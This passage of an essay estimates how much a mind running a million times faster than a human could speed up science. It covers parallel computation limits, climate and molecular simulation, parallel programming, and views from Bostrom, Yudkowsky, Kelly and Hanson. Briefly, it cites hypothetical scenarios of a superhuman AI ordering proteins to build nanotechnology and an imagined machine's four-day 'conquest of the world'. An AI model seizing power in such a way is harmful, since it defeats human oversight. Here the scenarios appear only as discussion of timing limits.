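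Data also have to fit in memory and reach the processors. The state of the 1.25 km climate model fills 8 terabytes, and Klocke and colleagues needed at least 2,048 chips to fit the model. Memory speed limits most of the computation, as in the brain simulations.

### Sorting scientific computations by span

The next table gives estimates of how long a million-fold em would wait for four computations, given enough processors to do all the work in each stage at once. One nanosecond per stage is a single clock tick at 1 GHz, which is far too short for a real stage of any complexity. One microsecond is about as long as a network hop takes.

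| Computation | Stages that must follow in order | Subjective wait at 1 nanosecond per stage | Subjective wait at 1 microsecond per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a million numbers | 20 | 0.02 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Eliminating 10,000 unknowns from linear equations | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| One simulated year of climate, in 10-second steps | 3.2 million | 53 minutes | 37 days |
| One simulated millisecond of molecular motion, in 2-femtosecond steps | 500 billion | 16 years | 16,000 years |

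Parameter sweeps, in which a scientist runs the same program with many different settings, have the most favourable structure because the span of the whole sweep is just that of its slowest run. Monte Carlo calculations, which estimate a quantity by averaging many random trials, are similar. Suppose a physicist follows a million particles through a radiation shield, at 10,000 steps each. One 1 GHz processor takes 10 seconds, or 116 subjective days for the em. A million processors can follow all the particles at once and average the results in 20 more rounds, so with fast communication the em waits about ten subjective seconds.

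Some Monte Carlo methods are harder to divide among processors. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians use to fit complicated models, each trial starts from the result of the previous one. An em could run many chains side by side, but each would need its own warm-up period before its results were useful.

Linear algebra underlies much of scientific computing, and more processors speed up some of its computations much more than others. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices requires calculating 100 million independent entries. Each entry is a sum of 10,000 products, which takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition. The work is about 2 x 10^12 steps and the span is 15. A million processors would take about 2 milliseconds, so the em would wait half a subjective hour, compared with 63 subjective years for one processor.

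Solving equations involves longer chains of dependent steps. The familiar method eliminates one unknown at a time, and each elimination changes the equations for the next. Methods with very short spans do much more work and tend to magnify rounding errors. For large problems, scientists often start with a guess and improve it repeatedly, but all the processors have to pool their results after each improvement before the next can begin. *Unified Strong-Field Dynamics Simulations from Atoms to Heterostructures* (2026) describes a test on a hydrogen atom with about a million unknowns. As the number of cores rose to 256, the time for the main part of the simulation fell from 300 seconds to 48, a speedup of 6.2. The gains were shrinking by then, because each core had little left to compute and spent more of its time exchanging data. The em's wait would have fallen from nine and a half subjective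 years to one and a half.

### Weather and climate

In a climate model, as in a brain model, processors can share the work within each time step, but the steps have to run in order. The 1.25 km model of Klocke and colleagues simulated 32.7 days per calendar day on 2,048 chips and 145.7 on 20,480, so ten times as many chips made it about 4.5 times faster. At the higher speed, each step covers 10 simulated seconds and takes 69 milliseconds, or 19 subjective hours for an em sped up a million-fold. A simulated year takes two and a half days, or about 6,900 subjective years.

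Simulating the year takes only about 3 million steps, so the model is slow mainly because each step takes so long. In principle, faster memory and communication could speed it up many thousands of times. But at present, adding chips soon stops helping. The 10 km version's speed levels off as it approaches 512 chips, when each chip has only about 10,800 columns of air and water to work on and is partly idle. The ocean adds a further limit because the program has to solve one system of equations for the whole sea surface. To do this, the processors exchange messages across the entire machine and do very little computing in between.

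A coarser grid allows longer time steps but leaves less work to divide among processors. Klocke and colleagues put the practical limit for their model on GPUs at about 3,200 simulated days per day, with grid cells 40 km wide. At that speed, the em would wait about 310 subjective years for each simulated year, and would have to replace storms and other small features with statistical estimates.

Human climate scientists find even the slower rates useful. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) presents a 124-year simulation of the global atmosphere with cells 2.6 km wide, which the team ran to support French climate services. With enough hardware, an em could run a hundred such simulations at once under different assumptions, but it would wait just as long for the first result.

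### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics comes closest to what Cannell feared. The program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Atoms vibrate so quickly that a typical step covers only about 2 femtoseconds (2 x 10^-15 seconds), while many proteins take microseconds or milliseconds to fold. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes 5 x 10^11 steps, one after another.

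Climate scientists can use extra processors to run a model on a finer grid, but a protein has a fixed number of atoms. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), a paper on a widely used molecular dynamics program, notes that common simulations of biological molecules contain tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms. To finish such a simulation sooner, the program has to compute each time step faster.

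*Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms on 12,000 nodes, with slightly less than one atom per core on average. This is about as far as the atoms can be divided, so adding nodes would mostly add idle cores. The team calculated the forces with nearly the accuracy of quantum mechanics and reached 149 simulated nanoseconds per day, a record for that accuracy. At this rate, a simulated millisecond would take 18 years, or 18 million subjective years for the em.

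The Cerebras Wafer Scale Engine is a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with hundreds of thousands of cores, so messages between neighbouring cores travel a very short distance. Researchers gave each atom its own core and simulated 800,000 tantalum atoms at 699,000 steps per second, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's announcement, *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*. That was 457 times the rate they got from Frontier, then the leading GPU-based supercomputer.

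Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the mold* that ordinary computers have failed since the mid-2000s to provide strong scaling for molecular dynamics, meaning faster runs of a fixed-size simulation as processors are added. On a wafer-scale processor, they reached 1.144 million steps per second with 200,000 atoms. At 2 femtoseconds a step, simulating a millisecond would take five days at that rate and ten years at the Frontier supercomputer's rate.

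This is an enormous improvement for human scientists, but the million-fold em would see only slightly more than one step per subjective second and would wait nearly 14,000 subjective years for the millisecond. These simulations also used a fairly simple formula for the forces in metals, in which only nearby atoms affect one another. Proteins in water involve electric forces that act over longer distances, so simulating them requires more communication between processors.

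For protein folding, the number of steps that must run one after another is harder to overcome than the total amount of computing. Cannell worried about the total, but an em could at least buy more processors to handle that.

Sometimes a program can split a long chain of dependent steps into shorter ones that run in parallel. Swinburne describes ParSplice, a method that builds one long simulation out of many short ones. Atoms in a solid often vibrate around one arrangement for a long time before they jump to another. Once they have stayed in an arrangement for a picosecond or two, their later behaviour no longer depends on how they got there. The chance that they are still there after a further time t is then e^(-kt), where k is the rate of escape.

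ParSplice uses this fact to generate thousands of segments at once, each beginning and ending in an arrangement where the atoms have settled. The program joins a segment to the main simulation whenever the segment's starting arrangement matches the point the simulation has reached. It has to predict which starting arrangements will be useful, much as an em might prepare its next experiments before knowing the result of the last one. The predictions are good when the atoms keep returning to the same few arrangements, and in some solids the method has produced microseconds of motion with hardly any wasted segments. Most of the predictions fail if the atoms keep moving to new arrangements. Researchers are still working out how to define suitable settled arrangements for biological molecules.

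### Computing later times before earlier ones

Other methods, called parallel-in-time methods, start work on later parts of a simulation before the earlier parts are finished. The idea goes back to 1964, and the best-known version, Parareal, dates from 2001.

Parareal divides the simulated period into slices and uses two programs, an accurate one, F, and a cheap approximate one, G. First G runs through the whole period and estimates the state at the start of each slice. Then F computes all the slices at once, each from its estimated start. The results don't join up, because the starts were slightly wrong, so the method corrects them in order:

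new start of next slice = G(new start) + F(old start) - G(old start).

F then runs again from the corrected starting values, and the process repeats. When the starting values stop changing, the two G terms cancel and only the accurate result remains. A poor G therefore means more rounds but does not make the final answer less accurate. With N slices, one processor per slice, and K rounds, the speedup is at most the smaller of N/K and 1/r, where r is the time G takes as a fraction of the time F takes.

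*Mean-element Parareal* (Hippke, 2026) applied the method to the motion of the eight planets over 5 billion years. With 6-day steps, this takes about 300 billion steps, one after another. Each step takes only 69 nanoseconds on one core, so sending part of it to another core would take about as long as doing the whole step. Researchers had therefore used extra cores only to run several simulations side by side.

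Planets are difficult for Parareal because a small error in the size of an orbit changes the planet's speed, so the planet drifts further from its correct position on every lap. In one of Hippke's slices, which last 986 years, Mercury goes round the Sun about 4,100 times. Parareal converges quickly only if G tracks changes in the size of each inner planet's orbit to about one part in 100 million. The obvious choice for G, the accurate program with longer steps, made the computation two to three times slower than a serial run. Hippke instead used equations from celestial mechanics to remove the short-term wobbles from the inner orbits, and got a good enough G with 2% of the computation that F needs.

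The full run fell from 5.8 hours on one core to 52 minutes on 64. A million-fold em would therefore wait 99 subjective years instead of 660. Hippke expects a speedup of about 10 with 128 cores. Since G takes 2% as much computing time as F, this design could never exceed a speedup of 50, so the em would still wait at least 13 subjective years.

The faster run on 16 cores also uses nearly five times as many core-hours as the serial run on one core, and it does not reproduce that run exactly. The Solar System is chaotic, so even two serial runs that differ only in rounding give completely different positions within about 100 million years. Hippke compared 16 serial and 16 parallel runs of a billion years each and found no significant difference in their statistics.

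Fluids are even harder to speed up. In *Space-Time Parallel Direct Numerical Simulation of Rayleigh-Bénard Convection*, Saupe, Lunet and colleagues (2026) simulated a layer of fluid heated from below on the JUPITER supercomputer. Earlier attempts to use Parareal on this problem had worked less well as the flow became more turbulent, so they computed the time steps in order but the four intermediate points within each step simultaneously. After dividing the fluid into smaller regions had stopped helping, this made their method about three times faster on four times as many GPUs. Compared with the better of two conventional methods, the gain was only a little over 30%.

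Two other recent tests had similar results. *Accelerating Microswimmer Simulations via a Heterogeneous Pipelined Parallel-in-Time Framework* (2026) divides both space and time to simulate microscopic swimmers. *Parallel-in-Time Solution of Allen-Cahn Equations by Integrating Operator Learning* (2025) applies Parareal to equations for how a mixed material separates into distinct regions, with a neural network as the program that needs less computation.

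| Computation | Hardware | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets over 5 billion years | 64 cores | 6.7 | The same serial code on 1 core |
| Heated fluid, largest grid | 4,096 GPUs | 3.0 | The same method on 1,024 GPUs |
| Microscopic swimmers | 8 GPUs | 6.2 | The same program on 1 GPU |
| Separating material, two dimensions | Up to 128 GPUs | About 6 | The accurate program run serially |
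| Separating material, three dimensions | Up to 128 GPUs | About 3 | The accurate program run serially |

Speedups of three to seven times are valuable to people who wait hours or weeks for a result, but they are tiny compared with a factor of a million. These methods are fairly young, and a patient em might find much better versions. The Solar System results suggest that it would need a specific insight into each problem, because the speedup there came from a theory of how planets move, and the generic version of Parareal made the computation slower.

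An em could also trade some accuracy for speed. Astronomers have equations that average over each orbit and follow only the slow changes in its shape and tilt. Hippke notes that solving these is orders of magnitude faster than following the planets step by step. An em couldn't use these approximations to answer questions that depend on the exact motion, but they might be good enough if it only wanted to know whether Mercury's orbit was likely to become unstable.

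## Why parallel programs are hard to design, and whether more thinking time helps

To make good use of parallel hardware, a fast em would need many insights like the one that sped up Hippke's Solar System calculation. The LessWrong commenter who answered Cannell thought the em would have plenty of time to find them. How far this is right depends on which difficulties a programmer can resolve by thinking and which show up only when the program runs.

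### Habits that hide parallel work

To divide a job among processors, a programmer has to find parts of it that don't depend on one another. Often the problem has plenty of them, but the usual way of writing programs hides them. The language designer Guy Steele, then at Sun Microsystems, made this point in lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), and concluded that programmers had to abandon the tricks that had served them well for 50 years. A good serial program does as few operations as possible, reuses its storage, and handles items one at a time while updating a running result. A good parallel program often repeats a calculation on several processors to avoid sending the answer between them. It also uses extra storage so that processors needn't wait for one another, and splits the problem into roughly equal pieces whose results it combines at the end.

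Adding numbers in pairs is an easy example. Steele's harder example is splitting a text into words. The obvious program reads from left to right and collects letters until it reaches a space, so each step depends on the one before. If several processors each take a piece of the text, a cut may fall in the middle of a word. Steele's solution is for each processor to record the letters before its first space, the complete words after that, and the letters after its last space. For the piece "the quick br", the record is "the", the complete word "quick", and "br". For the next piece, "own fox runs", it is "own", "fox" and "runs". Joining the two records completes the word "brown" and leaves "the" and "runs" at the ends, where each may be part of a word that continues in a neighbouring piece. With enough processors, a text of a million characters needs only 20 rounds of joining.

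The joining rule must be associative, meaning that joining a to b and then the result to c gives the same answer as joining a to the combination of b and c. Otherwise the answer would depend on which neighbours joined first. Each piece either contains a space or doesn't, so there are only eight cases for three pieces in a row. Checking those eight cases on paper proves that the grouping never matters, for any text and any way of cutting it up. An em could do this in a few thousandths of a calendar second without using a computer.

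Steele proposes a general method, which is to treat each step of a serial loop as a function that changes the program's state, and look for a compact way to describe the combined effect of many steps. Processors can then combine these descriptions in pairs, as they combine the records of words. Steele notes that finding such a description takes ingenuity, so a subjective century of thought might help with this sort of problem. But a compact description may not exist. For example, nobody knows how to describe the combined effect of a thousand steps of a climate model much more briefly than by writing out the steps themselves.

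### Dividing data, balancing loads and sending messages

Experienced programmers often say that finding the parallel work is the easy part. *Development of an Empirical Approach to Building Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hochstein, 2006) includes a belief collected from people who program supercomputers that dividing the data and balancing the load are much harder.

The Game of Life, a common classroom exercise, shows how the best way to divide work among processors can depend on the network. The game is a grid of cells, each of which switches on or off every turn according to the states of its eight neighbours. Suppose 100 processors share a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. If each processor takes a strip of ten rows, it needs the row above and the row below from other processors, or 2,000 cells every turn. If each takes a block of 100 by 100, it updates the same number of cells but needs only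 404 from other processors. Blocks therefore require less data to be sent, but a block has eight neighbours and a strip has two, so strips require fewer messages and could be faster on a network where each message takes a long time to arrive.

The programmer can also reduce communication by having each processor do more calculation, as Steele suggests. If each processor fetches a border two cells deep, it can update the border's inner ring itself and exchange data only every two turns. This adds 404 cell updates to the 20,000 it already does in two turns, or 2%, and halves the number of exchanges. If an exchange takes a microsecond, an em running a million times faster than a human saves one subjective second every two turns.

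Every cell in the Game of Life takes about the same amount of work, but in a simulation of sharks and fish, a processor whose block contains a large shoal has more work than one whose block is empty sea. If one of 100 processors has three times the average load, the other 99 wait for it every turn, and the whole machine runs at a third of its ideal speed. Cutting the grid into many small blocks and assigning them to processors at random evens the load but lengthens the borders. Moving blocks between processors during the run also requires messages.

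An em could compare all these designs on paper if it knew how long each operation and message took. Human programmers usually find it quicker to try a few and time them.

### Errors that depend on timing

A thread is a sequence of steps that a program carries out alongside others. Suppose two threads each add one to a shared counter that stands at 5. Each has to read the counter, add one, and write the result back. If both read it before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the threads act. They usually prevent it with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. But locks can cause deadlock. If one thread holds lock A and waits for lock B while another holds B and waits for A, neither can continue.

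These errors are hard to find because the same program can run in so many orders. If two threads take n steps each, the number of ways to interleave them is

(2n)!/(n!)^2.

Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and adding a third ten-step thread raises that to 5.6 trillion. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in 138 billion ways, and two of 100 steps each in about 9 × 10^58. Most of these orderings are usually harmless, so a fault may appear once in thousands of runs and disappear when the programmer tries to repeat it.

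Real bugs are simpler than you would expect from these numbers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 timing bugs, 31 of them deadlocks, from the records of four large programs: MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Forcing two threads to act in a certain order was enough to trigger 96% of the bugs every time. For 92%, it was enough to control the order of at most four memory accesses (single reads or writes of shared data).

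A tester can therefore look at small groups of accesses and ignore most of the complete orders. For two threads with 100 accesses each, there are about 276 million ways to choose and order four accesses that involve both threads. These tests are independent, so an em could run them side by side and wait for only one round. Parallel hardware also helps with bugs that appear at random. A programmer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bug that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and 3,000 processors can do those runs at once.

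Lu and colleagues could study only bugs that somebody had reported and explained clearly. They note that people under-report timing bugs because these bugs are hard to repeat. The study may therefore have missed the worst ones. To expose a timing bug, a test needs input data that reach the faulty code as well as the right order of steps.

The bugs were harder to fix than their simple patterns might suggest. Programmers fixed 73% of the non-deadlock bugs without adding or changing a lock, for example by redesigning a data structure, and many of their first fixes were wrong. They fixed 61% of the deadlocks by stopping a thread from taking a particular lock or other resource, which can cause a new race. An em would face another long wait after each wrong fix.

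An em could avoid many of these errors by choosing a safer design. Transactional memory, for example, is a language feature that makes a group of steps take effect all together or not at all. Lu and colleagues estimated that it could have prevented 39% of the bugs, and another 42% if its designers solved some practical problems, such as how to undo a message already sent. Basic versions could not have prevented the remaining 19%. An em free to choose its tools could also write in Steele's style, where pieces of a program share results only by joining them and no two threads change the same counter.

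### How much longer people take

If parallel programs took humans a thousand times as long to write as serial ones, an em running a million times faster than a human would still write them a thousand times faster than a human writes serial code, not counting time spent waiting for machines. The measured difference is much smaller. In *Parallel Programmer Productivity* (2005), Hochstein, Carver and colleagues recorded how long graduate students spent on class assignments, using compiler logs and the students' diaries. One class of 16 wrote the Game of Life as a serial program, then made parallel versions with two common tools, OpenMP and MPI. In OpenMP, all the processors use the same memory, and the programmer adds instructions to a serial program to mark the loops they can share. In MPI, each processor has its own memory, and the programmer writes out every message between them.

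| Version | Average effort | Average length | Calendar time for a million-fold em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 4.4 hours | 173 lines | 16 milliseconds |
| OpenMP | 5.0 hours | 195 lines | 18 milliseconds |
| MPI | 10.7 hours | 433 lines | 39 milliseconds |

The parallel hours are in addition to the serial ones, because the students already had a working serial program. The last column treats all the hours as thinking and typing, but the students also compiled and tested their programs. An em would spend nearly all its calendar time waiting for compiles and tests.

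The OpenMP version was hardly longer than the serial one, but the students spent an average of about 25 minutes on each line they added, compared with 1.8 minutes per line for the serial program. Most of the effort seems to have gone into deciding what to write, which a fast mind does well.

In several classes, the students' Game of Life programs ran about 4.5 times faster on eight processors than the serial version did. Only a handful of students supplied the figures behind that estimate. An em would also want a million processors, and Hochstein and colleagues warn that a good speedup on eight is quite different from one on 800.

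A later experiment used the simulation of sharks and fish. In *A preliminary empirical study to compare MPI and OpenMP*, Hochstein and Basili (2011) had some students use MPI first and others OpenMP first, then switch. The eleven students who produced usable data took an average of 9.6 hours (43%) less with OpenMP, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 19 hours. Only five students handed in correct programs with both tools, and for four of them the MPI program ran faster. A human might well choose OpenMP to save a day's work. An em running a million times faster than a human would do 9.6 hours of thinking in 35 milliseconds, so it should nearly always choose the harder tool if the program will run even slightly faster.

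In the first class that Hochstein studied, the time students spent on a program had no significant correlation with how fast it ran. This doesn't show that extra time is useless, since weaker students may need more of it. But skill seemed to matter more than hours. On one assignment, a graduate student who specialised in compilers wrote a program that ran about ten times faster than the best in the class, and took about as long to write it as the students took to write theirs. Hochstein had only two such experts, though, and the other's program was just 10% faster. An em would have time to become an expert, at least in anything it could learn by reading.

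### Programming with a two-hour wait

The nearest human equivalent of a fast em is the punched-card programmer of the 1960s, who had to wait for every result. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966) tested how such delays affected programmers' work. They asked 12 professionals with an average of seven years' experience to write two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program online, at a terminal that responded almost immediately, and the other offline, with a fixed two-hour wait for every run.

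| Program | Condition | Average debugging time, waits included | Average processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Online | 34.5 hours | 1,266 seconds |
| Algebra | Offline | 50.2 hours | 907 seconds |
| Maze | Online | 4.0 hours | 229 seconds |
| Maze | Offline | 12.3 hours | 191 seconds |

The delay made debugging take about one and a half times as long for the algebra program and three times as long for the maze. If the programmers waited for each result before submitting the next run, the average offline maze program needed at most about six runs. People who expect a long wait apparently manage with few tests. The offline programmers also used less processor time, which would fit with more careful checking beforehand. But that difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction in a second experiment with nine trainees.

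The evidence for the slowdown is rather weak. The difference in debugging time became significant only after Sackman and colleagues transformed the scores and adjusted for each person's coding skill. But the trainees also debugged significantly faster online. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Lampson objected that an earlier paper on the first experiment didn't address what its numbers meant. He thought this required an understanding of how people use an online system.

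Differences between the programmers made the effect of the wait hard to measure. Sackman and colleagues reported that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found that this figure mixed people who had worked online with people who had worked offline. Separating the two groups reduced the ratio to 14, and leaving out three programmers who had used low-level assembly language reduced it to 9.5. In a larger collection of experiments, the slower half of a group typically took about twice as long as the faster half. An employer of ems could copy the fastest programmer, which would help roughly as much as eliminating the two-hour wait.

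Two hours is also a short delay by an em's standards. To a mind running a million times faster than a human, a 30-second wait would feel about 4,000 times as long as two hours feels to us. Unlike the programmers of the 1960s, an em might have forgotten its program by the time the result came back.

### What thinking can replace

An em can do a lot of programming without a computer. It can design algorithms, prove them correct, and work out how many steps and messages they need. It can also trace a program by hand. At ten subjective seconds per step and eight hours a day, it could trace a million steps while it waited for a 30-second compilation. An ordinary 1 GHz processor can do that many steps in a millisecond, and the em would surely make mistakes, but many bugs appear within the first few hundred steps.

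Suppose a project needs 500 rounds of compiling and testing, at 30 seconds each. The machine time is about four hours and ten minutes, or 475 subjective years for an em that thinks a million times faster than a human. A human who thought for half an hour before each test would need 254 hours to finish the project. The em would finish about 61 times faster, even though it does all the same thinking in less than a second.

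If ten subjective years of careful checking reduced the number of tests to 50, the em would spend five calendar minutes thinking and 25 minutes testing, making it about 500 times faster than the human. A 30-second test lasts almost a subjective year for the em, so it saves calendar time whenever it can avoid a test by thinking for less than that. No human programmer has worked under these conditions, so we have little experience from which to estimate how far the number of tests could fall.

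Shorter tests would help even more than fewer tests, as the next table shows.

| Number of tests in a row | Length of each test | Total calendar wait | Total subjective wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 seconds | 4.2 hours | 475 years |
| 50 | 30 seconds | 25 minutes | 48 years |
| 500 | 30 milliseconds | 15 seconds | 174 days |
| 50 | 30 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds | 17 days |

Some tests are hard to replace with thought, such as those programmers run to tune a program for a particular machine. The results depend on how the compiler arranges the instructions, which data are in fast memory, and how busy the network is. According to a survey that Hochstein cites, tuning takes 12 to 18% of the effort of parallel programming.

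Hochstein's interviews with developers of large scientific programs suggest that an em could skip much of the tuning. None of these teams retuned their programs for each new computer. One developer said that getting the last bit of speed out of one machine takes considerably longer than inventing a new algorithm that is faster on all of them. The teams knew their programs so well that the first parallel version usually performed well. John McCalpin of IBM told Hochstein's research group that going further required understanding everything from the algorithm and the compiler to the operating system and the hardware. His previous team regularly got OpenMP programs to run well on 128 processors this way, but very few customers could repeat it. This supports the case for thinking time, because an em could spend decades reading about every layer of a machine, though it would still have to measure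 whatever the manufacturer left out of the manuals.

Numerical methods need tests as well. One of the teams worried more about whether an algorithm would remain stable than about coding mistakes, since small errors in some methods grow until they ruin the answer. Mathematicians can prove stability for many simple equations, but for complicated ones a trial run is often the only practical check.

The purpose of the program may change too. According to Hochstein and colleagues, scientists often use the results of one version to decide what the next should do. Even if a mind spent a thousand years designing an excellent program before first running it, the output might show that it needed a different one.

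### A compiler project of 100,000 years

Cannell's opponent was willing to spend 100,000 subjective years on the parallel compiler they both wanted to build first. That is about 37 calendar days for an em running a million times faster than a human.

In 37 days the em could run about 105,000 tests of 30 seconds each, one after another, or roughly one per subjective year. A human programmer who ran 50 short tests every working day would run as many in a little over eight years. The em could also run tests in parallel or use smaller ones, but measured by the chances to use one result to choose the next test, the project is closer to eight years of a programmer's experience than to 100,000.

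A much shorter project would probably be a better start. If the em spent a subjective century, or 53 minutes of real time, on a compiler that halved the 30-second wait, it would recover the time after about 210 tests. It could then use the faster compiler to build the next one.

It is doubtful that a human-like mind could work for 100,000 years. Hanson argues that learning makes a mind rigid, much as other complex systems become inflexible when they adapt to their surroundings, and he puts the limit at a few subjective centuries. A 300-year working life would pass in 2.6 calendar hours, and the compiler would take more than 300 such lives. Nobody has been able to test Hanson's claim, because the oldest people have lived only about 120 years and their brains aged as living tissue, which an em's need not do. Minds might become rigid sooner or later than he expects.

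The em's employer could avoid this by restarting from a saved copy of the young em whenever the old one grew stale. With 50-year careers, the project would need 2,000 copies in succession. If each spent its first five years learning what its predecessors had done, training would take only a tenth of the time. Hanson notes that training is cheaper when an employer trains one em and copies it many times, so a copy saved at the end of those five years could start several later careers.

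But the training would have to grow with the project. An em that wrote one book of notes and designs every subjective year would leave 100,000 books by the end, and a successor would need 274 years to read them all at one a day. Later copies would have to rely on summaries and trust most of the earlier work without checking it, as human scientists do. Copies of the same person might also keep missing the same idea, so it would make sense to bring in copies of other people occasionally.

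A research field with 5,000 people puts in 100,000 years of work every two decades. By Steele's count, academics had studied parallel computing for 50 years when he gave his lecture, and together they may well have put in that much work. They have produced good languages and libraries, but no compiler that can turn any serial program into a fast parallel one. An em would have an advantage because it could keep much more of the work in one mind. But if computer scientists are right that some problems have no short method, the em would still have to wait for those, even with a perfect compiler.

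## How much science a million-fold speedup would yield

Besides waiting for its computers, even an em with a perfect parallel compiler would have to wait for cells to divide, engineers to build instruments and planets to complete their orbits. The effect of a million-fold speedup on science depends on how much of the present delay comes from human thinking, and writers on the subject disagree very widely about that.

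### Thinking as the scarce input

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He describes one that does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. He expects such a mind to prefer digital objects because physical ones would seem almost frozen, and suggests that it might handle matter with microscopic limbs, which can move faster than large ones.

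Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for the value of speed at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He says that what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is mainly time, by which he means the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before somebody else had discovered electricity. He calls this serial causal depth, which is much the same thing as the span of a computation, applied to history. He also points out that Intel could have afforded to double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, but did not. He infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make.

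Later in the same essay, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky claims that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet it seems to him that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He compares this to a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong players. The crowd played much better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. If extra people are such a poor substitute for time, a machine that gives scientists more time to think could help science more than a large number of additional scientists.

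This evidence is limited because a decade of history includes ten years of experiments as well as thought, and a fast mind would add only the thought. If extra scientists achieve little because they are all waiting for the same slow experiments, faster thinking would achieve little too. Yudkowsky also concedes that the sociology of science is not his field, and offers several other explanations for the poor returns on extra scientists, including bureaucracy and a shortage of people who know how to do original research.

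He is more cautious about speed than his reputation suggests. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen once computers, which were doubling in speed every 18 months, were doing the research. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key continuing cause of progress. In one of his footnotes, an imagined machine complains that its four-day conquest of the world included 20,000 subjective years of waiting for custom-ordered proteins. That implies a speedup of about 1.8 million, with nearly all of the subjective time spent waiting for the proteins.

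### Experiments that take calendar time

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticizes a scenario in which a newly created superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some proteins from online laboratories, receives them by courier two days later, and uses them to build advanced nanotechnology. Even in this scenario, the wait for the courier would feel like about 5,500 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human.

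Kelly thinks the real waits would be far longer. To learn how cells age, biologists need data that nobody has yet collected, and collecting them takes days, months or years because intelligence can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He grants that scientists can run fast simulations of cells or atoms, but they still have to test those simulations against real cells and atoms, which takes as long as the real processes do. He expects a superhuman AI to ask questions no human would ask and to accelerate discovery significantly, but not to make it instant.

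Yudkowsky partly agrees. He sees no obvious way for faster-thinking humans to speed up high-energy physics, and he says that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated about telescope time. But he thinks these fields are unusual. Staff at a large telescope or accelerator schedule every minute of its time, whereas most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep. He argues that a laboratory that leaves its equipment idle for most of the week must be short of researcher time rather than instrument time.

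This is a good argument for a modest speedup but not for a million-fold one. A laboratory open for 40 of the week's 168 hours could use its instruments at most 4.2 times as much. After that, a faster researcher would have to wait for instrument time, as astronomers do for telescopes. Some equipment is already in use at night, such as incubators in which cultures are growing.

Yudkowsky's other reply is that investment would flow to instruments if they became the limit. Nobody can buy a faster brain today, so there has been little reason to pay for instruments that work faster than human researchers can use them. He acknowledges that instruments take a long time to build. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first protons collided in it in 2009, which would be a wait of fifteen million subjective years for a million-fold em. Fast designers might cut the design time to nothing,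 but somebody would still have to dig the tunnel and wind the magnets. Yudkowsky guesses that the wait might still look short from outside, because a fast civilisation confined to its computers would put everything it had into finding faster ways to act on the physical world.

Kelly's objection also appears in work by people who take very rapid AI progress seriously. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should prepare urgently for that possibility. But they allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, building supply chains for special materials and complying with regulations take time.

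### Why Hanson expects little extra growth

In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson argues that ems' ability to run faster than humans "should not much increase growth", even though he expects their economy to double every few weeks. He attributes this growth to stronger competition, the greater importance of computers and, above all, factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines. At present a company can get more machines within months, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up, so the supply of labour limits growth.

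His assumptions about cost explain why speed adds so little. The price of one fast em would also buy many slower copies that together did as much thinking. Speed therefore matters for work that cannot be divided among copies, but it does not change how much thinking the economy can afford.

Hanson and Bostrom are therefore making different comparisons, and they could both be right. Bostrom compares one fast mind with one human, and the fast mind is naturally far ahead, while Hanson compares an economy of fast ems with an equally expensive economy of slower ones.

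Hanson also expects innovation to matter less to ems than to us, because their economy could grow so quickly just by adding workers and machines. In his debate with Yudkowsky he gives another reason to doubt that a small group of brilliant minds could advance far faster than everyone else. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become radically more productive. Hanson concludes that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a big community of builders and users. A fast em could supply some of the small insights by thinking hard, but it would still have to wait for those that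 come from other people using the tool.

If Hanson is right about growth, however, that growth would answer part of Kelly's objection. An economy that doubled every three weeks would double 17 times in a year and end up more than 100,000 times as large. If laboratories grew along with it, ems could run far more experiments at once, though each experiment would take as long as before.

### Dividing research time into three

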